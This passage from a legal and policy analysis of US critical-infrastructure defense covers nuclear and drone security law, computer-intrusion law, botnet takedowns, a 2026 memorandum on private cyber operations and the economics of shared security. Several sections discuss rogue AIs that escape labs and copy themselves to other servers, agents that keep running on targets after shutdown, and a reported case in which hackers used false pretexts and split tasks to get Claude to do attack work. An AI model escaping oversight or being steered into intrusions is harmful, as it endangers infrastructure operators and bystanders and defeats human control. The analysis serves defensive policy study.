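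The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may also reduce what owners have to provide. In June, its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed removing the minimum of ten armed responders per site and cutting tactical drills from four a year to two. Plants could rely partly or, with the NRC's approval, entirely on police or other armed responders from outside. The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also covers matters such as drug testing, would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, and argues that plants would still have to defeat the design basis threat. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objected that owners could dramatically weaken their defenses. The proposal was apparently not yet final in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing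 for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same presidential order.

Nuclear owners already have to defend against cyberattacks. Cybersecurity accounted for 41 of the 61 security findings inspectors made at power plants in 2025, though the NRC expects the number to fall as owners' programs mature. A rogue AI that broke into a plant's computers would probably count as a cyberattack under the design basis threat, because that standard does not depend on who the attacker is. An owner would have a weak case for relying on the enemy rule, since a rogue AI is neither a foreign government nor, in current law, a person. No regulator or court seems to have decided the point.

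### Drones over the fence

A guard who may shoot at an armed intruder on the ground generally may not shoot at a drone above the plant. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, and the statute against destroying aircraft (18 U.S.C. 32) has no exception for landowners. Jamming the drone's radio link violates the Communications Act. Taking over its controls means accessing a computer without permission, and recording the signals between drone and pilot may count as wiretapping.

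Owners may still watch for drones. Cameras and microphones can detect one without intercepting its signals, and most drones must broadcast an identification number and a position that anyone nearby can receive. An owner who detects a drone can call the police, move workers indoors or shut down exposed equipment. Detectors that decode the content of the drone's control signals carry more legal risk.

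A 2018 statute, 6 U.S.C. 124n, lets trained staff of the homeland security and justice departments, including the Secret Service and the FBI, go further. They may seize control of, disable or destroy a drone that poses a credible threat to a facility the statute covers. To make this legal, Congress had to exempt them from the laws on aircraft sabotage, wiretapping and computer intrusion. The defense and energy departments have similar powers at certain sites under separate statutes.

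A power company therefore had to depend on federal officers who were rarely nearby. The National Governors Association's *Governors Applaud Congressional Action on Drone Threats* reported that police had uncovered attempts to use drones to damage power stations in Pennsylvania and Tennessee. Congress responded with the SAFER SKIES Act, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025, as part of the annual defense law. According to Route Fifty's *Defense law includes expanded counter-drone authority* (2026), it also renewed the federal agencies' powers through 2028.

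The act lets state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies stop drones that threaten critical infrastructure, prisons or large public events. Fox Rothschild's *Counter Drone Technology Coming to Your Town* (2026) notes that officers must first complete federal training and must use federally approved equipment. The justice and homeland security departments issued the operating rules on July 1, 2026. Walsh's *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement* (2026) reports that 29 governors asked in October for more federal training places. Many police forces were therefore probably not yet ready to use the new power.

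The Safer Skies Act protects private owners but doesn't authorize them to act against drones themselves. SecurityInfoWatch's *2026 Safer Skies Act paves the way for drone defense* quotes wording that gives this authority to any "law enforcement or correctional agency", and a utility's security department is neither. A drone can cross a substation fence in seconds, while the nearest trained officer may be an hour away.

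Congress had reasons to be cautious. More than a million drones were registered by the end of 2024, and most flights are legal, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026). A guard could easily bring down a lawful drone, and a jammer can disrupt other aircraft or telephones. Even jamming by the police is disputed. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, has challenged a Federal Communications Commission staff ruling that it thinks departs from the commission's own interpretation of jamming, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). In November the Department of Transportation set up a process for federal agencies to evaluate anti-drone equipment together and limit the risk to civilian flights.

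### Computers and the limits of authorization

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. 1030), which Congress passed in 1986, is the main federal law against hacking. It covers nearly every computer connected to the internet, including many abroad. The act makes it a crime to intentionally access such a computer "without authorization" and obtain information from it, or to intentionally damage one without authorization by sending code. "Damage" includes any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or programs. Intentional damage that causes losses of at least $5,000 in a year can bring up to ten years in prison for a first offense. Victims can also sue.

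The owner grants authorization on its own network, so it can inspect its machines, remove an intruder's software, cancel passwords and disconnect whatever it likes. It needs permission to do any of this on someone else's machine. The statute has no exception for victims of hacking, even if they act only to stop an attack in progress. It does exempt lawfully authorized investigative, protective and intelligence work by government agencies, so the split between guarding and pursuing is part of criminal law.

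The 2015 information-sharing act sets the same limit. It expressly permits companies to monitor their own systems and run defensive measures on them, and to do the same for others who consent in writing. Its definition of a defensive measure excludes anything that destroys, substantially harms or gives unauthorized access to a system whose owner has not consented. If the act lapses, companies will lose that explicit permission, but they can still clean their own machines without breaking the computer fraud act.

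In practice, an owner's options run from clearly legal to clearly illegal:

- **Blocking.** A utility may refuse traffic from a hostile address at its own firewall. It does not have to prove who is using the address, and a mistake usually harms only the utility and the people trying to reach it.

- **Decoys.** An owner may set up a fake server, known as a honeypot, to waste an intruder's time and study the intruder's methods. The owner controls the server, so the computer fraud act is not an obstacle. Recording an intruder's communications requires an exception to the wiretap laws, and there is one for network operators protecting their own property. The owner should also make sure that the intruder cannot use the decoy to attack other people.

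- **Beacons.** A beacon is a hidden feature in a file that contacts the owner when someone opens a stolen copy. A simple one loads an image from the owner's server, which reveals the internet address of the computer that requested it. This is probably defensible, because any web page gets the same information from a visitor. A beacon that searches the thief's disk or erases files there looks much more like hacking. The statute does not mention beacons, and courts have given little guidance on where the line falls.

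- **Entering the attacker's server.** Reading a page that the server shows to every visitor is probably legal. Logging in with a password found in the attacker's malware is not, and the law makes no exception for an owner that only wants to delete its own stolen files.

Some companies have apparently entered suspected attackers' computers. In 2010 the *New York Times* reported that Google, while investigating a major break-in, had gained access to a computer in Taiwan that it suspected of being a source of the attack. Engineers found evidence there of attacks on at least 33 other companies. Prosecutors never publicly charged Google, but the Justice Department advises victims not to enter or damage other people's systems.

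### Should owners be allowed to hack back?

Hacking back means entering an attacker's computer in response to a break-in. Representative Tom Graves, a Georgia Republican, tried to legalize a limited form of it with the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which he introduced in 2017 and again in 2019. Neither bill reached a vote in the House.

The bills would have allowed beacons that help identify an attacker, provided they did not destroy data or disable the attacker's computer. After notifying the FBI, a victim of a persistent intrusion could also have entered the attacker's computer to identify the attacker, watch its activity or interrupt the attack. The victim could not have destroyed other people's data on that computer, endangered public health or safety, or broken into the computer of an innocent intermediary. It could still have faced civil lawsuits, and prosecution in other countries.

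The best argument for such a law is that police cannot keep up. The FBI investigates a small share of intrusions, often long after the data has gone, and many attackers live in countries that will not extradite them. A large bank or technology company may have better technical staff than the local police and can act while the attacker is still connected. As the Taiwan case suggests, looking inside the attacker's machine can also reveal other victims who do not yet know they have been attacked. Supporters add that attackers would be more careful if their targets could strike back.

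Critics reply that victims often cannot tell whose machine they are looking at. Attackers routinely work through computers they have hijacked, so a company chasing a criminal may end up inside a hospital's server. The company could also destroy evidence or interfere with an investigation it knows nothing about. If the attacker is a foreign intelligence service, the company could provoke retaliation against the whole country. Police can make the same mistakes, but they normally need a judge's approval to search someone's computer, and other agencies can warn them off a sensitive target.

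Graves's bills barred companies from breaking into innocent third parties' computers. This was sensible, but it took away much of the bills' practical value, because a victim usually sees a third party's hijacked computer before it sees the attacker's own. A company that followed the rules would often have had to stop there. To go further, it would have needed to identify the next computer's owner correctly.

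The case for hacking back changes when the attacker is a rogue AI, because deterrence matters less and speed matters more. But the AI's copies would probably run on many strangers' computers, where a company's mistakes would do the most harm. If companies used autonomous tools to keep up, they would be releasing more AI agents into other people's systems.

Congress has not changed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to allow hacking back. President Trump addressed private cyber operations in an August 2026 memorandum, but a memorandum cannot amend a criminal statute.

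### Who may delete a rogue AI?

Suppose a rogue AI is attacking a regional power company. Who may lawfully delete it depends on where it is running.

The power company may delete the attacking AI from its own machines. It can cut the connection, stop the program and wipe the disk without asking a court or the AI's developer, and it may hire a security firm to do the work. The company would be wise to save a copy of the affected disk first, because investigators may need it and other victims may learn from it. The copy must be kept where the AI cannot run.

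The law is less certain about what the company may keep. A copy of the AI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, may be a developer's trade secret, and nobody has settled how far a victim may study or share weights placed on its systems without its consent. Physical risks also limit what the company can do. If the AI has taken over equipment that balances the grid, an immediate shutdown could cause a blackout, and the company would still have to meet its safety and reliability duties.

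**On a rented cloud server**, what the power company may do depends on who holds the account. If the power company rents the server, it can shut it down much as it would its own machine. If the AI is using someone else's account, the power company is allowed only to report the abuse to the cloud provider. The provider owns the hardware, and its contract usually lets it suspend a customer whose account is attacking others. Suspension is generally safer than deletion because it stops the AI while preserving the evidence and the customer's data.

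A provider will find it harder to justify looking inside an attacker's account than switching it off. The Stored Communications Act restricts when providers may disclose the contents of customers' communications. It makes exceptions for disclosures that protect the provider's own property and for disclosures to the government in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. A provider might therefore be able to stop an attack but not tell the victim everything it found.

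If the AI has stolen an innocent customer's account and the provider deletes everything, the customer could lose important work. Whether the customer could recover damages is unsettled and would depend largely on the contract. If the AI opened the account itself under a false name, it is unclear who the customer is, because an AI cannot make a contract on its own behalf under US law. The provider would probably be safe in closing such an account, but no general federal law requires it to do so just because a victim asks. A provider abroad would follow its own country's law.

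The power company may not delete the AI from **a stranger's hijacked computer** without permission. Suppose the AI is running on a dentist's office server in another state. Deleting it would alter data on the dentist's machine, which the power company has no right to do, even though the AI has no right to be there. The dentist can delete it or authorize the power company's security firm to do so. This works for one server whose owner can be reached, but with 10,000 hijacked machines, many owners would be impossible to find in time.

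Federal agents can act without the owners' consent if a judge issues a warrant. Since 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let one judge authorize remote searches of damaged computers in five or more judicial districts. That power applies only in an investigation of computer damage under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes people and organizations. If an AI escaped by accident and nobody intended any break-in, there might be no crime to investigate. Early in an attack, a judge would probably still issue the warrant, since agents could reasonably suspect that a human was responsible. Whether a judge could issue one would be a harder question once a developer admitted that the AI was its own and had escaped.

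The exemption for government agencies only partly solves the problem. It covers "protective" activity as well as investigation, but the activity must be "lawfully authorized", and the exemption does not itself grant that authority. Congress granted authority to stop drones in 2018, when it listed who may do so and which criminal laws would not apply to them. It has passed no comparable statute for stopping a rogue AI on a third party's computer.

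## Who carries out interdiction in practice?

Companies already carry out much of the interdiction that the partnership model assigns to the state. They take over attackers' internet domains through civil lawsuits, and they close attackers' accounts without asking anyone's permission. Government agents do the work that is riskiest for bystanders, changing the software on strangers' computers, and in the United States they usually get a judge's approval first. In August 2026 President Trump ordered a program that would involve hired companies in that work too.

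### The FBI and the KV botnet

Hackers working for the Chinese state, known to security companies as Volt Typhoon, took over hundreds of routers in American homes and small offices. They sent their traffic through this botnet, a group of hijacked devices under one attacker's control, to hide its Chinese origin while they broke into infrastructure companies. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, most of the routers were old Cisco and NetGear models that no longer received security updates. Their owners could have protected themselves only by replacing routers that still seemed to work.

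The government first tested its method on the same models as the infected routers to make sure they would keep working normally. In December 2023, with a court's authorization, agents accessed the infected routers, deleted the malware, and blocked the routers from communicating with the devices that controlled the botnet. They collected no content from the routers. The FBI then notified the owners. Where it could not find an owner's contact details, it asked the internet provider to pass on the message.

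The repair was temporary because restarting a router removed the FBI's blocks and left the device open to reinfection, so the department urged owners to replace their routers. It credited "numerous private-sector entities" with making the operation possible but did not name them. Lumen, a company that runs part of the internet's backbone, worked against the botnet. Its researchers published an analysis of the botnet in December 2023. They later reported that the hackers had tried to rebuild it that month and that Lumen had blocked traffic to their servers.

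Such operations can be much larger. The Justice Department announced in *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China* that in September 2024 the FBI disrupted another Chinese state-sponsored botnet, with more than 200,000 devices in the United States and abroad, despite the hackers' attempt to prevent it. The number of machines is therefore not the main obstacle, at least when they all run the same malware and accept the same commands. Speed is a bigger concern, since US agencies had publicly warned about Volt Typhoon's campaign in May 2023, seven months before the FBI cleaned the routers.

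### Microsoft and Lumma Stealer

Lumma Stealer was malware that copied passwords, bank details and cryptocurrency wallets from infected computers. Its developer, apparently based in Russia, sold criminals subscriptions to it. Microsoft counted more than 394,000 infected Windows machines between mid-March and mid-May 2025.

On May 13, 2025, Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, a team of lawyers and investigators, sued Lumma's operators in a federal court in Georgia. The court's order allowed Microsoft to seize, suspend or block about 2,300 domains. Infected computers looked up these domains to find the servers that collected the stolen data. More than 1,300 of the domains then led infected computers to Microsoft's servers instead, a technique called sinkholing that let Microsoft see where the infections were.

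Governments played a smaller but important part. The Justice Department seized five domains that Lumma's customers used to log in and manage their stolen data. It seized the first two on May 19. The next day, the operators told customers about three replacements, which the department seized on May 21. Europol and a Japanese cybercrime center helped shut down servers and domains in their own regions. Cloudflare, whose network the criminals had used to hide their servers, put warning pages in front of Lumma's sites and suspended accounts.

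Microsoft didn't access the infected computers, so the malware stayed on them. The court had given the company power over domain names and the businesses that maintain them. According to the security firm Check Point, Lumma's developer told customers that law enforcement had also broken into the main server and wiped it. If that is true, law enforcement did something that no American civil court could have authorized Microsoft to do to a server in Russia. Trend Micro, another security firm, found that Lumma attacks had nevertheless returned to roughly their earlier level by July.

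Microsoft had used the same approach before. In 2020 a court in Virginia let it disrupt TrickBot, a botnet that other criminals paid to use, and US Cyber Command attacked the same network. *Private Sector Hackers*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, describes the two efforts as coordinated and expresses doubt that courts can approve such operations quickly enough or with enough technical knowledge. In the Lumma case, however, only eight days passed between the lawsuit and the public announcement, though that would still be too slow against an attacker that spreads in hours. Mapping the 2,300 domains probably took longer than getting court approval.

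### Anthropic and the hackers who used Claude

An AI company can stop some attackers without going to court. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had cut off a group using its model Claude to break into other organizations. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers had told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company, and had split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote attack code, and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per attack.

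Anthropic noticed a hacking campaign in mid-September 2025 and investigated it for about ten days. It closed the hackers' accounts as it found them, notified the victims and shared its findings with the authorities. The hackers had gone after about 30 targets and broken into a small number of them.

Anthropic closed the hackers' Claude accounts, which the victim organizations could not have done themselves. For them, this was interdiction, because it stopped the hackers outside their own systems. Anthropic acted only on its own service, so from its side the action looks more like an owner cleaning its own network than like a pursuit. It needed no warrant because its customers had agreed to terms that forbid hacking. The hackers stayed free and could continue with another company's model, or with one they had downloaded and ran themselves.

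Outsiders also had to take much of Anthropic's report on trust. Some security researchers complained that it contained few of the technical details they would need to check its claims, including the attribution to China. Weaker checks may be acceptable for closing accounts, but not for breaking into computers abroad, because closing the wrong customer's account does far less damage than wiping the wrong server.

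### An arrangement nobody designed

*Public-Private Cybersecurity* (Texas Law Review, 2017), by law professor Kristen Eichensehr, describes this mixture of public and private action. Companies were already dismantling botnets, finding and fixing previously unknown software flaws, publicly blaming foreign governments for break-ins, and defending private networks against foreign intelligence services. The government sometimes acted more like a customer, for example when it bought information about software flaws.

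Eichensehr compared this with ordinary privatization, as when a state hires a company to run a prison. There, the government chooses which function to hand over and controls the contractor through a contract. In cybersecurity, companies had mostly chosen their own functions, often without a contract. Legal scholars worry that privatization weakens accountability, openness and fair procedure, and Eichensehr thought those worries were more serious and harder to address without a contract to write protections into. She also found that companies often served the public well, sometimes better than the government, but considered this a lucky overlap of interests that could end.

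In the Lumma case, Microsoft's interest in protecting its customers and the reputation of Windows overlapped with the public's interest in having fewer passwords stolen. But Microsoft was not obliged to sue, and nobody could have ordered it to go after a different botnet that mattered more to hospitals than to Microsoft.

### From the March strategy to the August memorandum

The Trump administration's national cyber strategy of March 6, 2026, promised to "unleash the private sector by creating incentives to identify and disrupt adversary networks", PYMNTS reported. *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Olsen, Geltzer and colleagues, 2026) lists the strategy's six pillars, of which the first is to "shape adversary behavior" and the fourth is to secure critical infrastructure. The strategy left unclear what companies would do. CyberScoop reported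 that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told an audience soon afterwards that he wanted companies to tell the government about the threats they saw, and that he was not talking about them "engaging in a cyber offensive campaign".

Five months later, on August 12, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, which directs officials to create a program for companies to spy on and attack foreign cybercriminals on the government's behalf. The memorandum covers "cyber surveillance operations", which secretly enter a computer without its owner's permission to gather information, and "cyber effects operations", which manipulate, disrupt or destroy data, computers or the equipment they control.

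A company would have to pass vetting and sign a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security before it could propose targets. It could use information from other companies or from federal, state and local agencies, so a bank or a water utility could pass on what it knew about an attacker without doing any hacking. Two executive directors, one from each department, would run the program through the National Coordination Center, a federal law enforcement body. The directors would have to consult each other, check that each operation did not interfere with other agencies' work, and approve it in writing before the company acted.

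The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, note that the memorandum leaves open whether someone more senior could approve one. An operation below that limit could still do a great deal of harm, for example by knocking out a cloud server that hundreds of uninvolved businesses share. The memorandum does not specify how officials will weigh such effects, a question that the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* (2026) raises.

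If a company finds that it has mistakenly hit an American, or a computer in the United States, it must stop, limit what it keeps, and tell the National Coordination Center immediately. The memorandum also allows, but does not require, the departments to demand a bond of at least $1 million, which the company would lose by breaking its contract. Some summaries incorrectly call the bond compulsory. A $1 million bond would hardly deter a large defense contractor, though it might keep out some of the small firms that the program is supposed to attract.

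The program is far more restrictive than the hack-back bills in Congress. It also rests on a different legal theory, because the memorandum leaves the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act unchanged and relies on that law's exemption for government investigations. Cooper and Chertoff point out that no court has squarely decided whether the exemption protects a company working for the government.

### Groups that may or may not work for a state

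The program may target only a "foreign group" that commits cyber-enabled crime against Americans, the US government or US interests. It may not target groups that are part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction. But officials are to assume a group is not state-run unless "clear intelligence" shows that it is.

Analysts blamed a part of Iran's armed forces for the water attacks of July 2026, but as of August the US government had not confirmed it. If officials had suspected a foreign group but lacked clear intelligence about its ties, the presumption would have made it an eligible target. A private company could then have attacked Iranian military computers with federal approval, on the assumption that they belonged to criminals.

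Officials could still have refused, and the memorandum requires them to take other government interests into account, but the presumption favors action where the evidence is weakest. Under the memorandum, a criminal gang that receives money or protection from Moscow but chooses its own victims would remain a lawful target. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* overstates the restriction when it reads the memorandum as forbidding operations against any group associated with a state. It is more convincing when it warns that distinguishing criminals from state agents can take months, by which time the chance to act may have passed.

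### Would a rogue AI count as a target?

A rogue AI with no people behind it would probably fall outside the program. The memorandum does not define "group", but the word normally refers to people, and the rest of the definition is written as if a group has members who commit crimes and may answer to a government. An AI system cannot commit a crime under current US law. It is also unclear what would make an AI foreign, since its developer could be from one country, its computers in another and the people it harms from a third.

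Suppose an AI escapes from a US laboratory, copies itself to servers in Brazil and Germany, and attacks a power company in Ohio. The directors could not name a target, because no foreign group has done anything. If the laboratory were Chinese, they could name a foreign company, but an accidental escape would not make that company a criminal organization. The program would fit better if a ransomware gang had released the AI or was protecting it, because officials could then approve an operation against the gang and its servers, including those running the AI.

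Early in an incident, nobody may know which of these cases applies. The memorandum's presumption would not help, because it concerns whether a group has ties to a government, not whether a group exists. Officials might reasonably suspect human hackers and approve an operation, then have to stop it when they learn that the attacker is a runaway program. Copies of the program on American computers would raise a further problem, because the memorandum requires any necessary authorization, from a judge or otherwise, before an operation directed at Americans.

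The president could widen the definition with a new memorandum, but that would not create the missing legal authority. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) summarizes remarks by Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, who stressed that the memorandum cannot override the laws on hacking and electronic surveillance. Under the program, a company can do only what the two departments may lawfully do themselves, and it remains unsettled what they may do about a rogue AI on other people's machines.

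### Slow progress since August

The two directors were supposed to issue operating procedures within 60 days, by October 11. It is unclear from public reporting whether they did. Four days after the deadline, the administration was still moving to staff the program's leadership, according to *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026). How the government would pay and protect companies was also unresolved.

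In the spring, Cairncross had played down the idea of companies going on the offensive. In September he defended the program, arguing that letting businesses help the government deter cybercrime would benefit all Americans (Geller, 2026, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*). The directors must send the White House a first status report by early February 2027. The memorandum does not require them to send it to Congress or publish it, and some of the program's rules are in a classified annex. If companies have already carried out operations, the public may not hear of them.

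### Should companies do this work?

Americans reported losing more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the White House fact sheet on the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*. The FBI can pursue only a small share of the cases.

Some companies also have skills and information that rival a government's. CSIS notes that large technology firms operate vast infrastructure and in some cases have "state-grade intelligence capabilities". Google has set up a unit to disrupt attackers, as Microsoft did years ago. When someone attacks Windows computers or uses a cloud service to send malware, Microsoft or the cloud provider may see it before any agency does. CSIS also expects the program to let smaller and more specialized firms into a market that a few large defense contractors dominate.

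The claim about skill is less convincing for identifying attackers. At the Institute for Security and Technology's event, Jason Kikta, a former Cyber Command official, called it "farcical" to suppose that companies would do this better than the National Security Agency. The agency can intercept foreign communications, which companies ordinarily may not do. Companies have records that the agency lacks, such as who rented a server and how they paid, so each side would probably do better with the other's information. Companies can share these records without doing the hacking themselves.

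Speed is the hardest part of the case to assess. Nick Leiserson, of the same institute, argued that the program can offer fast operations or careful coordination, but not both. A company that acts without checking may wreck an investigation just before prosecutors bring charges, while one that must clear every operation with several agencies will wait about as long as the FBI would. Hired companies would add staff to prepare and carry out operations, but the same two directors would have to approve every operation. The program may therefore increase the number of routine operations against scammers without making the government much quicker in an emergency.

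A company that attacks the servers of a criminal gang or foreign service also risks retaliation against itself or its customers. According to CSIS, companies worry about their employees' safety, particularly if the administration uses the program against Mexican drug cartels. If a company belongs to a group that also runs data centers or telephone networks, retaliation could harm the infrastructure the program is meant to protect. A state faces retaliation too, but it has diplomats, intelligence services and armed forces to manage the conflict.

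A hired company also has a financial interest in finding more targets. Kikta called the program "a perpetual motion machine for billable threats" in a post quoted by CyberScoop's *Trump turns to private sector in offensive hacking operations memo* (2026). The danger depends on how the government pays. A fee for each operation would reward companies for bringing weak cases to the directors, while a fixed fee for keeping a team available would not.

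Accountability is in some ways better under the program than in the informal arrangement that Eichensehr described, because there would be a contract, a named official who approved each operation, and a duty to report mistakes. No official approves a company's own decision to close an account. But a takedown like Lumma leaves a public court file, while people abroad whose computers the program damages might never find out who was responsible, and the memorandum gives them no right to compensation. Crowell's *License to Hack* (2026), another law firm's analysis, adds that companies get no protection from civil lawsuits over damage to bystanders, and that a criminal trial could force them to reveal their tools and the names of staff.

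A company could even end up in a worse legal position than before. Bailey said some laws let service providers monitor and protect their own networks because they are private. A provider that does the same work on the government's behalf may lose that freedom and have to respect constitutional limits on government searches. It would also be protected only while it followed its instructions exactly. "They're buying a lot of risk without much protection", he concluded. CSIS wants Congress to protect participants from legal liability for the first year, and suggests that officials start with a list of approved targets and a small pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency.

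A pilot of that kind is a sensible way to test the idea, since seizing a digital wallet is unlikely to shut down a hospital. The case for letting companies carry out more destructive operations is weaker. The FBI has cleaned hundreds of routers and disrupted a botnet of 200,000 devices, with companies supplying information and technical help. If the FBI is short of staff, Congress could give it more, or the government could hire contractors to build tools for federal employees to operate. Leiserson noted that companies have traditionally provided the military with equipment and left operations to US forces.

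### AI agents in the pursuit

The memorandum does not prohibit companies from using AI agents. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, an August 2026 analysis by a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says the administration is probably open to their use. The government is already acquiring the technology. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI in classified systems. In June, press reports suggested that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency use its Mythos model for offensive operations. Even if only federal employees carried out interdiction, they would probably depend on private developers for their best tools.

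Agents are hard to reconcile with the program's legal basis, which is close government control, with written approval before each operation. Bailey believes that a company keeps its protection only if it has no discretion of its own, but an agent is useful in a pursuit because it has discretion. The directors could approve each step, but that would lose the agent's speed. Or they could approve a goal, such as "disable this gang's servers", and let the agent work out the rest. It is doubtful that approving only a goal would amount to control.

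Cooper and Chertoff warn that an agent that gets around its limits would, by definition, be acting outside government supervision. The Supreme Court has recently held that contractors cannot claim the government's immunity for conduct the government did not specifically order or authorize. A company whose agent strayed into a foreign hospital's network might therefore have to defend itself without that immunity.

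Just Security proposes eight safeguards. Before an agent enters the program, its operators should test it on realistic, isolated copies of computer networks. Senior officials should certify that it is fit for use, and political leaders should certify that its use is appropriate, with notice to the relevant committees of Congress. During an operation, people should be able to monitor the agent in real time and restrict it or shut it down, and an unalterable log should record its actions. Officials should choose the agent's targets from a narrower list than the one for human hackers. Companies that misuse an agent should face heavier penalties, and reporting requirements, including to Congress, should be stricter when an agent goes beyond its limits.

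The testing requirement is itself risky, because a test range for government hacking agents would have to contain systems built to break into well-defended networks. OpenAI's agents escaped from such a test in 2026. The shutdown requirement may also be hard to meet. An operator can stop an agent that runs on the company's own servers, but an agent that has installed parts of itself on a target's computers could keep working there after the operator cuts the connection. Requiring agents to run only on computers the operator controls, and to send only simple commands to the target, would make the shutdown requirement much easier to meet, but it would also limit what an agent could do against an AI that moves from one machine to the next.

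## Will owners protect enough if protection is left to them?

The harm attackers do depends partly on how many easy targets owners leave them, however well the FBI or a hired company pursues them. Under the partnership model, most owners decide for themselves how much to spend on protection. Economists have long suspected that owners will spend too little, because other people bear much of the harm when infrastructure fails and because one owner's precautions may do little good if its neighbors take none.

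### The owner's loss and everyone else's

In January 2019, on the coldest day of the year, a fire broke out at a small natural gas pumping station in rural Michigan. According to the Congressional Research Service, the governor urged residents to turn down their thermostats to keep the gas distribution system from collapsing, and carmakers temporarily stopped production. Consumers Energy, the utility that owned the station, lost equipment and business. The carmakers also lost money, but the utility had little commercial reason to consider their losses when deciding how well to protect the station. The company blamed the accidental fire on high winds, but sabotage could have had the same effect.

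Suppose a backup for such a station costs $50 million and would save the owner $30 million in expected losses and everyone else $100 million. An owner that considers only its own costs and savings will not build it, although the region would gain $80 million overall. Economists call the harm to outsiders a negative externality.

Competition makes the problem worse. *Protecting Critical Infrastructure in the EU* (Hämmerli and Renda, 2010), a Brussels think tank's task force report, described how companies become more efficient by cutting spare capacity, stocks, staff and maintenance, which look like waste until an emergency, when they keep the service going. Privatization also left governments dependent on companies for resilience, and they could not easily see what the companies were doing about it.

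### Two firms with a shared risk

An owner may underspend on protection even when it considers only its own interests. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, explained why using airline baggage. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but at the time almost no airline screened bags transferred from other carriers. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 had travelled from Malta through Frankfurt to reach the plane in London.

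The same reasoning applies to two companies with connected computer networks. A company that does not protect itself has a probability p of directly suffering a loss L. Protection costs c and removes that direct risk, but it does not stop an unprotected neighbor from passing on a loss, which happens with probability q. A company can suffer the loss only once.

If the neighbor protects itself, the company either pays c to do the same or accepts an expected loss of pL, so it protects itself when c is below pL. If the neighbor does not, a company that protects itself pays c and still expects to lose qL, while one that does nothing expects to lose pL + (1−p)qL. The factor (1−p) appears because the neighbor's lack of protection matters only if the company has not already suffered the loss directly. The company therefore protects itself only when c is below p(1−q)L, which is less than pL.

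With L = 100, p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, the limit is 20 when the neighbor protects itself and 18 when it does not. The table shows one company's expected total cost.

| Company | Neighbor | Expected cost if c = 19 | Expected cost if c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects | Protects | 19 | 25 |
| Does not protect | Protects | 20 | 20 |
| Protects | Does not protect | 29 | 35 |
| Does not protect | Does not protect | 28 | 28 |

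When protection costs 19, each company does best by copying the other. Either both protect themselves and pay 19, or neither does and each expects to lose 28. If neither is protecting itself, each needs only a believable assurance that the other will start, because neither would then gain by backing out.

When protection costs 25, an assurance is not enough, because each company saves money by doing nothing, whatever the other does. Neither protects itself, and each expects to lose 28. Both would be better off paying 25, but if they agreed to do so, either could cut its cost to 20 by breaking the agreement.

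More neighbors can make the problem much worse if the threat can spread. A bomb can destroy only one plane, so adding airlines barely changes the calculation. But a computer virus can copy itself to every machine on a network, and so could a rogue AI. Given the numbers above, each unprotected neighbor then reduces the most a company is willing to pay by a tenth, leaving about 7 with ten unprotected neighbors and about 0.1 with fifty. Kunreuther and Heal showed that this amount approaches zero as the network grows.

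The effect also works in reverse, so a regulator may not have to require protection from every company. Suppose eleven companies are connected and protection costs each of them 15. No company will want to protect itself if none of the others does. But if a rule forces eight of them to protect themselves, each of the other three has at most two unprotected neighbors. Its limit is then at least 16.2, which is above the cost, so it will choose protection voluntarily.

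Kunreuther and Heal assume that protection never stops a problem spreading from a neighbor, which is too pessimistic for many computer systems because an owner can separate its network from others. In *Interdependent Defense Games*, Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz (2012) allowed protection to block some or all of what a neighbor passes on. If it blocks everything, a company with an unprotected neighbor will pay up to 28 instead of 18, because protection now removes both its own direct risk and the risk from its neighbor. An unprotected neighbor then gives the company a reason to spend more. Owners can therefore protect their systems separately, as the first premise of the case for the existing division requires, but only if they can operate with their connections cut or filtered. Braham's water plant did this by staying offline, which required keeping a worker on site.

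### When one attacker can try every owner at once

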